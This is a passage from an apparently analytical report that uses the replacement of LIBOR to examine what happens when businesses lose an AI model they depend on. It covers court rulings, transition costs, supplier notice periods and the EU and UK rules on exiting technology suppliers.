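The FCA was perhaps too harsh about bonds. It argued that issuers had time to ask bondholders for consent, and that where a vote failed, the parties had chosen to stay on a rate that was about to end. But a vote can also fail because a minority blocks it or because most holders do not take part.

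### Standard Chartered's preference shares

This had already happened to Standard Chartered, a British bank. *Standard Chartered Plc v Guaranty Nominees Limited and Ors* (Flaux and Foxton, 2024) recounts that the bank issued $750 million of preference shares with no maturity date in 2006. After ten years at a fixed rate, the shares paid a dividend of 1.51 percentage points over three-month LIBOR. In January 2023 the bank asked investors to approve a switch to SOFR with the usual spread adjustment. Turnout was low, and 67% of the votes were in favour, short of the 75% the bank needed.

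English law governed the shares, so the bank used synthetic LIBOR from July 2023. It then asked the High Court what to do when synthetic LIBOR ended. Several investment funds with interests in the shares argued that the bank would have to redeem them. Synthetic LIBOR ended while the court was hearing the case.

The court ruled on 15 October 2024, two weeks before the bank had to start using a new rate. It found that the contract contained an unwritten term requiring a reasonable alternative once LIBOR was unavailable. *Standard Chartered PLC v Guaranty Nominees Limited* (2024), the High Court's summary of the ruling, gives the main reasons. LIBOR was a way of measuring banks' borrowing costs over time, not the purpose of the contract. The parties had plainly intended a floating rate, and the contract's several fallbacks showed that they wanted dividends to continue. A forced redemption would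 have ended a long-term investment that only the bank had the right to end.

The reasonable alternative was Term SOFR plus 0.26161 percentage points, the same formula as synthetic LIBOR. The court thought similar reasoning would probably apply to debts whose terms did not provide for LIBOR's end. Linklaters' *Easy fix for 'Tough Legacy' LIBOR* calls this the first High Court case on the question.

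The ruling doesn't show that English courts would have rescued these contracts anyway, or that synthetic LIBOR was unnecessary. The court could easily identify a reasonable rate because ARRC, ISDA, the Fed and the FCA had all endorsed it and many contracts already used it. In 2021 a judge would have had much less to go on, and thousands of contracts might have been waiting for an answer at once.

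### PennyMac and the fixed rate that survived

PennyMac Mortgage Investment Trust, an American company that invests in mortgages, had issued similar shares in 2017. They paid fixed dividends of 8.125% or 8%, depending on the series, and were due to switch in 2024 to three-month LIBOR plus nearly six percentage points. If LIBOR was unavailable, PennyMac was to ask banks for quotes. If that failed, it was to use LIBOR from the previous dividend period or, if there was no such period, keep the previous dividend rate.

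LIBOR's panel closed before the floating period began. The first two fallbacks failed under the Act, and PennyMac said that the third fixed the dividends permanently at their original rates. Roberto Verthelyi, a shareholder, sued on behalf of investors. He argued that Congress had meant to stop floating-rate contracts from becoming fixed, and that SOFR would have given the shares dividends of about 11.19% and 11.35% in March 2024. At 11.19%, $25 of the first series would pay about $2.80 a year instead of $2.03. He said the shares had lost $40 million in total market value.

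A federal appeals court ruled for PennyMac on this point on 19 August 2026, in *Verthelyi v. PennyMac Mortgage Investment Trust* (Bress, 2026). The court relied on the Act's definition of a replacement as "a benchmark, or an interest rate or dividend rate", which can include a fixed dividend rate. Verthelyi had cited testimony by the Fed's general counsel that the law should deal with contracts that turned into fixed-rate ones, but the court gave the testimony little weight compared with the Act's text. The court also considered it irrelevant whether the parties had meant the fallback only for a temporary interruption.

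The case is not over. The court sent it back without deciding whether the third fallback is void for another reason, that it depends in some way on a LIBOR value. It also didn't decide whether a court can enforce the Act's stated aim of a "clearly defined or practicable" replacement.

For now the Act treats two similar cases differently. It converts a note that would have frozen at the last LIBOR into a SOFR note, but a share that freezes at an earlier fixed dividend may stay frozen. The English judges considered what the parties had wanted and kept the dividend floating. The American judges asked whether the written fallback could still operate, an approach that respects private contracts more but left PennyMac's investors with a frozen dividend, the kind of result the planners had tried to prevent.

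Bress wrote that the court knew of no earlier ruling on any part of the Act. More than three years after the switch, this is encouraging evidence that the law prevented most of the litigation Congress had feared, though it doesn't cover disputes settled privately.

### Why lawmakers and the FCA could act

Congress had to be willing to change contracts between private parties, and support from lenders and investors helped. Eighteen trade groups signed SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on LIBOR Contracts* (2021), which warned Congress that trillions of dollars of contracts had no suitable terms for replacing LIBOR. The successor rate also had five years of published data by the time the contracts switched, and there was a standard formula for the difference between the two rates. Without the data and the formula, it would have been much harder for Congress to defend declaring the new rate equivalent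 to the old one.

The FCA needed to be able to publish a harmless imitation of LIBOR. The problem with LIBOR was how banks produced it. Contracts depended only on the resulting number, and a formula could supply a similar number without the banks.

An AI supplier could copy part of this by keeping a withdrawn model's name and sending requests for it to a different model. The insurer's payment program might then run as before. But the FCA could check the synthetic rate by reading one short formula, whereas the insurer would have to test the new model's decisions on real claims, including unusual ones. And if the old model was withdrawn because its judgements were dangerous, a replacement that imitated it closely enough to leave the insurer's work unchanged might well be dangerous too.

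## What the LIBOR transition cost and who paid

Nobody has published an audited total for the cost of replacing LIBOR. In its closing report, ARRC says only that the work took the private sector "billions of dollars and millions of hours", without giving a breakdown. "Millions of hours" is probably a figure of speech rather than a count. Wells Fargo alone had hundreds of employees working on LIBOR full or part time in early 2021. If 300 people spent half their working year on it, the bank used about 300,000 hours that year.

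The other figures are forecasts and budgets from before dollar LIBOR ended. Most come from consultancies that sold help with the transition and stood to gain if clients thought the job was large. The banks mostly declined to say what they were spending.

### Forecasts and budgets

Oliver Wyman's *What Does a Migration Away from LIBOR Mean for Financial Services Firms?* (2018) cites early industry estimates that some banks might each have to spend more than $200 million on the transition. The consultancy compared this with the cost of preparing for the euro, the year 2000 computer problem and MiFID 2, a large package of EU rules on financial markets. US authorities had fined Barclays considerably more than $200 million in one month of 2012.

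GlobalCapital's *Market yet to back IBOR exits with budget* reports an early survey by trade bodies in which only 11% of market participants had set aside money for the transition. By March 2020, Oliver Wyman's *What If LIBOR Transition Is Postponed?* (2020) put the cost to the whole industry at "well over" $5 billion.

The accountancy firm EY provides the most useful evidence because it asked banks about their budgets. Its *IBOR transition readiness* (2021) summarises interviews with 28 banks, held between November 2020 and January 2021, about LIBOR and similar rates. Most of the global banks expected to spend over $100 million each in 2021. According to American Banker's *Libor exit to cost global banks $100 million each this year*, which covered the same survey, 85% of domestic banks had budgeted less than $25 million. About a third of the money was for technology and about a quarter for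 amending contracts. Most of the firms expected their spending to fall below $50 million over 2022 and 2023.

These budgets suggest that $5 billion was too low. If twenty of the thirty or so most important global banks spent $100 million each in 2021, they spent $2 billion that year alone, and many had been paying for dedicated teams since 2018. Thousands of smaller banks, fund managers and companies had costs too. But actual spending may have differed from the budgets, and some of the technology money may have gone towards replacing old systems that banks would have had to replace anyway.

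### Cost per contract and cost per dollar

In separate, undated guidance on contracts, EY estimated that a global bank might have more than 250,000 contracts that referred to LIBOR or a similar rate and would probably outlast 2021. Finding and amending them might cost more than $50 million:

$50 million / 250,000 contracts = $200 per contract

Both numbers are lower limits, so the $200 average is only a rough guide. Still, $200 buys less than an hour of a commercial lawyer's time in London or New York. A bank could keep the average that low only if it changed most contracts in bulk, for example through ISDA's protocol, and negotiated very few one by one. Hard cases cost far more. Standard Chartered had to organise a vote of its investors and then go to the High Court over a single issue of shares.

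People sometimes compare the cost of the transition with the value of the contracts, which makes the cost look tiny. The ratio depends heavily on which measure of value they use.

| Value compared with a cost of $5 billion | Amount | Cost as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar LIBOR contracts, end of 2016 | About $200 trillion | 0.0025% |
| LIBOR contracts worldwide, Oliver Wyman's 2018 figure | $240 trillion | 0.0021% |
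| LIBOR contracts worldwide, mid-2018 | About $400 trillion | 0.00125% |
| Dollar loans, mortgages, bonds and related securities only | About $8 trillion | 0.06% |

These percentages would not help anyone forecast the cost of a similar project, because the work did not grow with notional value. If amending any contract costs $200, that is 0.00002% of a swap with a notional value of $1 billion, but 0.2% of a $100,000 business loan. A forecaster would do better to count contracts, computer systems and customers, and to estimate how many of the contracts would need individual negotiation.

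### Finding LIBOR

Few banks had a full list of their LIBOR contracts, so they had to find the contracts before they could amend them. Many of the terms existed only on paper, so staff scanned the documents, and software turned the images into text and picked out the passages on interest rates, sometimes with the help of machine learning. Banks then had to record what each contract provided for if LIBOR ended, in a form their other systems could use.

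The search went well beyond loans and swaps. EY expected a global bank to have several thousand contracts with indirect exposure, such as supplier agreements that used LIBOR to set a penalty. A bank that collected payments on loans owned by others would neither gain nor lose when the rate changed, but it still had to send out the right bills.

Some banks in EY's survey did not have enough in-house lawyers to deal with old contracts, and were thinking of hiring more or inviting outside firms to bid for the work.

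### Changing the calculations

LIBOR was also built into the software that valued contracts, measured risk and sent bills. EY estimated that a bank might have to change more than 200 applications, some its own and some from suppliers, just to record the new fallback terms and apply them.

Derivatives systems were easier to change than loan systems. To value a swap, a bank uses a curve, which is a set of expected interest rates for different future dates, and moving to SOFR mostly meant building a new one. Loan systems were older and did more of the daily administration. In *Libor switch spells trouble for loan systems*, a senior source at an American investment bank describes them as "a lot more complicated."

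A loan system that had looked up one LIBOR rate a quarter now needed a new rate for every working day, and customers still wanted advance notice of what they would owe. In a survey of treasurers by NeuGroup, a network for corporate finance staff, one bank was reported to be planning to send an estimate about two weeks before the payment date, using the latest daily rate, and correct any error in the next bill.

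Suppose the company with the $10 million loan gets such an estimate with 14 days left, and SOFR then rises by a quarter of a percentage point for all of those days. Ignoring compounding, the estimate is too low by:

$10,000,000 × 0.25% × 14/360 = about $972

The calculation is simple, but no one had needed the old software to do it. The system now had to store both the estimate and the true figure, carry the difference into the next quarter, and still calculate the right amount if the company repaid the loan in between.

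Many American lenders later avoided this trouble by using Term SOFR, but ARRC did not recommend it until half a year after the banks had described their budgets to EY. Some of those banks must have paid for changes they turned out not to need for most of their loans.

### Testing the systems and telling customers

Front-to-back testing follows a contract through every system that handles it, from the first entry to the customer's bill and the bank's accounts. Half of the banks in EY's survey considered this testing a high or very high risk to their plans, and only 29% had fully established who would lead it.

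An invented example shows why banks could not rely on testing each program separately. Suppose every contract passes through ten programs, and each program handles 99% of contracts correctly. If the errors are unrelated, about 90% of contracts get through all ten correctly. A bank with 250,000 contracts would have nearly 24,000 with at least one error.

Banks also needed to explain the change to customers and keep proof that they had done so, because a borrower who ended up paying more could later complain that the bank had misled it. Oliver Wyman had warned in 2018 of lawsuits and bad publicity, with millions of retail customers affected. For proof, some banks relied on their managers' meeting notes, while others recorded calls, asked customers to confirm their choice by email, or sent a letter setting out what the two sides had agreed.

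Some banks planned to amend each loan contract only once to bother customers less. That was sensible, but it gave the banks a reason to wait until the replacement terms were settled, which probably added to the rush in 2023.

### Who paid the direct costs

Banks paid most of the direct cost. In some cases, such as amendments to securitisations, it was unclear who should pay. Claude Brown, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told American Banker that this was a major source of dispute between banks and investors, but that banks had absorbed the cost in most cases.

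Large banks had more to do but knew more about the problem. Simon Woods, who led EY's work on LIBOR, thought smaller firms were at greater risk because they might not have paid attention or might not be able to afford the work. He compared them with the small firms that had trouble with trade after Brexit. According to the head of a firm that trained people to use SOFR, many fund managers and large non-financial companies were only starting the transition in early 2021.

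The long transition made the cost easier to bear, since a bank that started in 2018 could spread the work over five years of budgets. When the pandemic began in 2020, Oliver Wyman expected banks to be tempted to freeze their programmes, and advised them not to. It pointed out that LIBOR's end date, unlike the Y2K deadline, could be moved, perhaps by a year or two. Regulators later gave the main dollar settings another eighteen months, but EY expected costs to rise if banks had to keep their programmes going for longer.

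The US government paid very little beyond its own staff time. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, concluded in *H.R. 4616, Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act of 2021* (2022) that the law on old contracts would have no effect on federal spending. Some federal student loans and mortgages used LIBOR, but the office expected agencies to choose the same replacement rate with or without the law. The estimate covered only what the law would add, so it left out the years of work that the Federal Reserve and other regulators were already putting in.

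### Did borrowers pay through higher loan prices?

Banks could pass some of the cost on by charging more for loans. Kim and colleagues looked for this in 819 loans made between January 2015 and December 2019, about 41% of them after Bailey's speech of July 2017. They split the banks into two groups by how much of their earlier lending had used LIBOR, and compared how each group's spread, the margin that borrowers pay on top of LIBOR, changed after the speech.

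Suppose the average spread rose from 1.80 to 2.10 percentage points at banks that relied more on LIBOR, and from 1.80 to 1.87 at other banks. Something that affected all banks, such as a weaker economy, might explain a rise of 0.07 points in both groups. The remaining 0.23 points in the first group would be the effect of heavier reliance on LIBOR.

The study found roughly this, after adjusting for the loan's size and length, the borrower's and bank's finances, and credit market conditions. The spread rose by about 12% more at the heavier users, or 0.23 percentage points on an average spread of 1.89. On a $10 million loan, the company would pay about $23,000 more a year. The heavier users also became more likely to ask for collateral and attached more conditions to their loans.

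The researchers checked this result in several ways. Prices in the two groups had moved together before the speech. When they assigned banks to the groups at random, a thousand times, the average effect was close to zero. They also found no effect when they pretended the speech had taken place in April 2016, and no sign that the heavier users' borrowers had become riskier.

The effect disappeared in loans that named another benchmark besides LIBOR, and it was much smaller where the borrower had dealt with the bank before or where more banks competed to lend. This pattern fits the idea that banks passed on the cost when they could. But some of the estimates are too large to take literally. They imply that, relative to the other banks' loans, spreads nearly doubled for new customers and rose more than fivefold in the least competitive markets. With only 819 loans in total, some of these groups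 must have been very small.

The main result deserves caution too. It is the difference between two groups of banks, so if the lighter users of LIBOR also raised their prices because of the speech, the result leaves out that increase. The sample also ends three and a half years before the last dollar panel closed. In 2019 lenders did not know what the spread adjustment would be or whether Congress would act, and they may have charged for uncertainty that later went away.

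The size of the effect also suggests that borrowers were paying for more than administration, since an extra $23,000 a year is over a hundred times EY's average cost of amending a contract. It is more likely that banks were charging for a risk they expected to carry, the one the regional banks described, that SOFR would not rise with their own funding costs in a crisis. The higher prices can't simply be added to the banks' own costs, because any part of them that covered the administrative work would be counted twice.

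### When the government pays: Huawei and ZTE equipment

The United States took a different approach to telecom equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese companies it considers a threat to national security. Under a 2019 law, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reimburses eligible carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment. Most are small, with two million customers or fewer. According to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Clarifies Reimbursement Eligibility of Costs* (2026), they can claim for new equipment, outside engineers, legal fees and their own staff's time.

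Congress at first provided far too little. FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion and the original grant at $1.9 billion. Carriers were therefore offered only about 39.5% of their approved costs (FCC, 2026). A rural carrier with $10 million of approved costs could count on $3.95 million and had to find the other $6.05 million or wait for more funding.

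Many small carriers waited for the money. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury, and in May 2025 the carriers began to receive it, with one year to finish the work. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 with help from a radio-frequency auction that had raised $3.57 billion. Auction proceeds are also public money, so the public still paid for the programme.

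The work sped up once it had full funding and a deadline. Carriers had completed 13 of the 126 projects by the FCC's report of December 2025 and 53 by mid-June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Because the money and the deadline arrived together, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

More than half of the projects were still unfinished a month after the deadline of 8 May 2026. The FCC had given 26 companies more time (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026), and it added four rural carriers in June (Neenan, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026). The extensions ran for three to six months, and the agency did not expect to repeat them. Level 3 has until May 2027. The FCC had first turned it down for lack of funds and later gave it just under 30% of its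 approved costs.

Carriers faced some problems that money could not solve. In the latest progress reports that the FCC describes, about 35% of carriers had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. About 15% were short of workers, 15% had lost time to the weather, and 11% were waiting for permits or access to sites. Banks replacing LIBOR also ran short of skilled people, but they did not have to wait for equipment deliveries or better weather.

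Reimbursement also takes a lot of administration. By the end of May 2026 carriers had filed 57,743 claims, and the FCC had approved $1.49 billion, about 30% of the original estimates. The FCC hired Ernst & Young to help check the claims and proposed a $14,000 penalty against a company that refused to let inspectors in. The checks seem to have worked, since less than 0.1% of payments turned out to be improper. But carriers have to pay people to prepare the claims. In September 2026 the FCC confirmed that carriers could recover these costs even after their deadline for removing the equipment, as long as they filed in time.

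LIBOR's replacement needed no such fund because most of the bill fell on firms that could pay it and had years to do so. The largest users were banks, whose supervisors could insist that they spend the money. The rural carriers lacked the cash, and when the funding finally came, they had little time left. An order to remove an AI system could easily affect both kinds of firm. The insurer in the earlier example could probably pay for the work over several years, but a small repair shop that uses the same model might be more like a rural carrier. A government that wanted to help the shop would need to have the money ready before it set the deadline.

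## What AI contracts and regulations say about leaving a supplier

As with LIBOR contracts, nobody keeps a register of the organisations that depend on a particular AI model. Finance has the best substitute, because its regulators regularly ask firms what they use and who supplies it.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

The most detailed recent figures on outside AI suppliers come from Britain. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey, run with the FCA, that 196 banks, insurers and other firms answered, 105 of them in full. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms rated highly material to their business, the outside share rose from 35% to 53%. Different firms answered in the two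 years, which may explain part of the change, but a rise that large is hard to explain by sampling alone.

凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) reported that only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety.

Three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships in the 2026 survey. Models were less concentrated in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), where the top three suppliers made up 44% of those that firms named. That share had risen from 18% in 2022, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025).

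The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of the financial firms surveyed used models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, 57% used Google's, 35% used those of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and 15% used those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. These shares add up to 183%, so the average firm used nearly two of the four. Having two suppliers may not make it easier to leave one, because a firm may use one for claims and the other for marketing, and may not have tested either on the other's work.

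Most of these figures also show the number of supplier relationships, not how much work depends on each one. If an insurer uses one supplier's model to process 95% of its claims and another's to translate the staff newsletter, it reports one relationship with each.

Models inside bought software are even harder to see. Suppose the insurer licenses a program that estimates repair costs, and the program's maker sends every photograph to an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud. The insurer has a contract only with the software maker, so it might not mention OpenAI when answering a survey. A bank looking for LIBOR could at least search its contracts for the word. The Financial Stability Board suggests that authorities measure this indirect exposure by asking what share of a firm's bought applications rely on AI. It also found that surveys generally leave out the AI suppliers, who would know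 more about this exposure.

How quickly a firm could replace a supplier matters most for removal, and the evidence on this is the thinnest. The board had answers from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and saw little sign that they were examining in depth how easily suppliers could be replaced. It proposed collecting estimates of the cost and time of switching. The Bank of England has since said that its AI Consortium, a group of public and private bodies, is working on the risk of depending on a few model suppliers.

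### How much notice suppliers give

AI companies retire models often, partly because old ones take up computing capacity that new ones need. They publish minimum notice periods for customers whose software uses a model through a programming interface, or API.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Models labelled "preview" may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or legal compliance requires it. In August 2026, its *Deprecations* page included a promise to give "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but that sentence was gone by November.

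In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. It gave 181 days' notice for Claude 2 in January 2025 and 189 for Claude Opus 3 in June 2025, but 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced since December 2025. Anthropic also lists an earliest likely retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release, which customers can plan around. It released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and retired it exactly a year later.

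Once a model has gone, requests to it fail. The insurer's payment program would get an error message in place of a repair estimate.

Customers have no general right to stay on an old version. OpenAI says developers may sometimes be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, but they have to ask its sales team. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore bring a model back, but customers cannot require it to.

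Customers can usually keep their ordinary data, since their own software sent the questions and received the answers. But the supplier keeps the weights of a fine-tuned model, which is one it has trained further on the customer's examples, such as the insurer's past claims. The insurer still has the claims, but OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they were built on. OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service, and existing customers can't start new fine-tuning after 6 January 2027. An insurer that loses its fine-tuned model after that date won't be able to use the service to replace it.

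A supplier can also end the whole contract. Anthropic's standard commercial terms in 2025 let either side do so without giving a reason, though Anthropic had to give 30 days' notice. Large customers can negotiate better terms but seldom publish them.

### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that users protested and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Some of these customers had told OpenAI that they needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

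OpenAI (2026) made its second attempt on 29 January 2026, when it gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said this was because it had improved the newer models' personality and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that this was about 100,000 people. They protested again, and some began using GPT-4o through the API to build copies, but this time OpenAI kept to its date.

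Business customers could use GPT-4o a little longer, until 3 April, in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up with its own instructions. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company then moved these automatically to the closest newer model. Like synthetic LIBOR, this changed what the customer's set-up relied on without changing the set-up itself.

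The date GPT-4o became unavailable depended on how a customer had bought it, because cloud companies that resell a model can set their own dates. The dates below for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, come from an answer on Microsoft's support forum.

| How the customer used GPT-4o | Last day or shutdown date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary use | 13 February 2026 |
| Azure, standard deployments of two versions | 31 March 2026 |
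| ChatGPT, custom GPTs on business and education plans | 3 April 2026 |
| Azure, reserved capacity and some other deployments | 1 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, version of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's API, versions of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI announced the last date on 14 October 2026, giving three months' notice instead of the six it promises for generally available models. GPT-5 got exactly six months. OpenAI may class these versions differently, but it has given no explanation.

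The replacement can change during the notice period too. In August 2026 OpenAI was telling GPT-5 customers to move to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. An insurer that began testing promptly would have spent the summer on a model that OpenAI then stopped recommending. When OpenAI ended Sora 2, which generates video, it gave six months' notice but listed no replacement.

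LIBOR's administrator also set the end date, but only after years of public discussion, and the FCA could compel it to keep publishing the rate. OpenAI chose to restore GPT-4o in 2025, and nothing in these events suggests that an unhappy customer could have forced it to.

### Rules that require an exit plan

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires banks, insurers and most other financial firms to have an exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. Firms must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan has to identify alternatives and show how the firm would move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house without disrupting its business.

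DORA also requires certain contract terms. The supplier must return the firm's data in an easily accessible format if the service ends, and for critical functions it must keep providing the service during an adequate transition period. The definition of a technology service is broad enough to include a hosted AI model, but it is less clear whether the supplier would have to keep a particular model available during the transition. A supplier could argue that it is still providing the service when it offers the insurer a newer version, even if the insurer's payment program doesn't work with that version.

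DORA lets European supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none that mainly develops AI models. So supervisors can examine the cloud provider through which a bank reaches a model more easily than the model's developer.

The EU Data Act gives customers in every industry a right to switch between "data processing services", a term written with cloud computing in mind. Most of its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. A supplier can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and must then normally complete the switch within 30 days. If that is technically impossible, the supplier can take up to seven months. If the insurer gave notice on 1 February, it would normally have switched by the beginning of May, and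 would then have at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027 suppliers may no longer charge for switching.

Whether this applies to AI services depends on the definition, which does not mention AI. It covers on-demand network access to shared computing resources that can grow or shrink as needed. An AI model that customers reach through an API seems to fit, and software sold as an online service generally does. Suppliers are exempt from several of the duties for a model they have built specially for one customer.

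Even where the Act applies, it helps mainly with data. Customers can take their inputs and outputs, but not the supplier's trade secrets, which would probably include the weights of a fine-tuned model. Only suppliers of basic computing infrastructure have to help customers get comparable results from a new service. Other suppliers have to offer open interfaces and data in a standard format. The Act does nothing for customers who want to keep using a model that the supplier is retiring.

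On paper, Britain puts more of the duty on suppliers. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. The regulators' rules, in force since January 2025, require a designated company to have measures for ending its services in an orderly way, including transferring them to someone else and returning the customer's assets. But in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any companies. Separately, Britain's banks and insurers must have exit plans for their material outsourcing, including for the sudden loss of a supplier.

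In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for US federal agencies, told them to guard against lock-in when they buy AI. Its memo recommends contract terms on moving data and models elsewhere, transferring knowledge to agency staff, and clear pricing. Agencies have a better chance of getting these terms before they sign a contract, while vendors are still competing for it.

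An executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If a vendor breaks these terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model. The budget office told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order. Few rules cover who pays for removing an AI system, and this one does not apply when an agency removes a model because the agency's policy has changed or because the vendor has retired the model.

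### Powers to take one system off the market

Regulators can also end the supply of a particular system. Under the EU's AI Act, a national authority can investigate a system that it finds to be a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority can require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.

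Withdrawing an AI system stops further supply, while a recall also affects those who already have it and can include disabling the system or taking it out of service. A withdrawal might therefore leave the insurer's claims model running while new customers were turned away, but a recall could stop it within three weeks. For general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, the European Commission can itself require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It gained its enforcement powers in this area on 2 August 2026.

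As adopted in 2024, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 only if their design changes significantly after that date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main high-risk rules by up to 16 months for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and by a year for AI in regulated products. It also proposed moving the cut-off date to match. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, but private users have no such deadline. The Act's bans on a few practices, such as scoring people's social behaviour, apply to both old and new systems.

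American bank regulators similarly restricted new LIBOR contracts and let old ones run, but those old contracts had an end date. An unchanged AI system could in principle keep its exemption indefinitely, but its supplier may retire the underlying model after a year or so. The user of a high-risk system would then have to replace the model, and a regulator could well regard that as a significant change of design, which would end the exemption. The insurer would probably not be affected, because the Act's high-risk list includes pricing for life and health insurance but not car claims.

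The United States has mostly acted through settlements with individual companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused the photo app company Everalbum of misleading its users, and in 2021 required it to delete facial recognition models it had developed with their pictures. In 2023 the commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security purposes for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them, and tell outside companies to do the same.

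These cases show that an American regulator can get a model destroyed, not just switched off. They show much less about what happens when companies still depend on the model. Rite Aid had stopped using its system in 2020, more than three years before the settlement, so no store had to change how it worked overnight. An order against a model that thousands of companies used could leave them needing a replacement immediately, and neither the American settlements nor the EU's recall power provides one.

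### What a fallback clause for AI would need

ISDA's fallback for swaps named the event that would trigger the change, the new rate and the adjustment. An AI clause needs a test in place of the adjustment, and it has to deal with time and cost, which ISDA could mostly leave to the published end dates and to each firm. For the insurer, the clause might provide:

1. The clause takes effect when the supplier announces a retirement date, when a regulator or court orders the model off the market, or when its errors on a fixed monthly sample of claims exceed an agreed limit.
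2. The insurer then moves to the first available option that has passed the test: the supplier's named successor, a named rival's model, or assessors who take fewer claims and have longer to answer brokers.
3. The test uses 2,000 closed claims that the supplier has never seen, some of them from a bad storm. The substitute has to come close to experienced assessors' decisions in total and on individual claims, and has to produce answers that the payment program can read.
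4. The supplier keeps the old model running unchanged until 30 days after a substitute passes, for up to six months, unless a regulator forbids it.
5. The supplier pays for testing and rework if it retires the model early or if the model was withdrawn for breaking the law. Otherwise the insurer pays.

The third trigger is modeled on LIBOR contracts, which could switch to another rate once the regulator declared that LIBOR no longer represented its market. An AI model can also remain available after it stops being good enough, for example because its repair estimates don't reflect changes in cars.

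The size of the test matters because the worst errors may be rare. Suppose a substitute wrongly refuses one in 200 valid claims. The chance that a test of n valid claims contains none of these errors is 0.995^n. With 300 claims, that chance is about 22%, so the insurer could easily miss the problem. With 1,000, it is under 1%. Claims from unusual events need their own sample, since a model might handle ordinary collisions without error and fail only on hail damage.

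The time limit then has to be long enough for the work. If the insurer needs three weeks for testing, six for changing its software and four for running both models side by side, the move takes 91 days. Anthropic's 60 days would be a month too short. The 92 days that OpenAI gave API customers for GPT-4o would leave one day to spare, and its usual six months would be more than enough. An insurer that had already tested a second model could save most of the first nine weeks.

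The suppliers' published retirement terms contain some of this clause already.

| Part | What the published terms provide | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The supplier's announcement of a retirement date | A regulator's order, or a decline in quality |
| Substitute | Usually a recommended newer model from the same supplier | A rival's model or a return to manual work |
| Performance test | Advice to test before switching | An agreed sample and pass mark |
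| Time | At least 60 days at Anthropic, and usually two weeks to six months at OpenAI | A link between the shutdown date and a successful test, and any minimum in safety cases |
| Payer | Nothing | Any rule on who pays for testing and rework |

Suppliers have a fair reason to resist the fourth part of the clause. If every customer could keep an old model running until its own test succeeded, the slowest customer would decide when the supplier got its computing capacity back. A six-month limit partly solves this problem, and the customer could pay for the capacity, as some of OpenAI's customers may already be able to. Even with payment, it would not be sensible to keep serving a model that had turned out to be dangerous, so the insurer would then need an option on its list that it could use at once.

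A trade body could write standard terms for what triggers a switch, how long it may take and who pays for it, much as ISDA did for swaps. Small firms with no bargaining power would benefit most. The test for a replacement model would be harder to standardise, because an insurer and a repair shop that use the same model need it to be good at different things, whereas two banks with the same swap need the same replacement rate.

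## Rebuilding software and human skill when an AI system is removed

Even with a good exit clause, an insurer that loses its AI model has to decide claims some other way. It can fit a different model into its software or give the work back to people. When banks rewrote their loan systems for SOFR, programmers could check each result against the formula for the loan's interest, but an insurer has no formula for the right decision on a claim for a damaged car.

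### Why no formula converts one model into another

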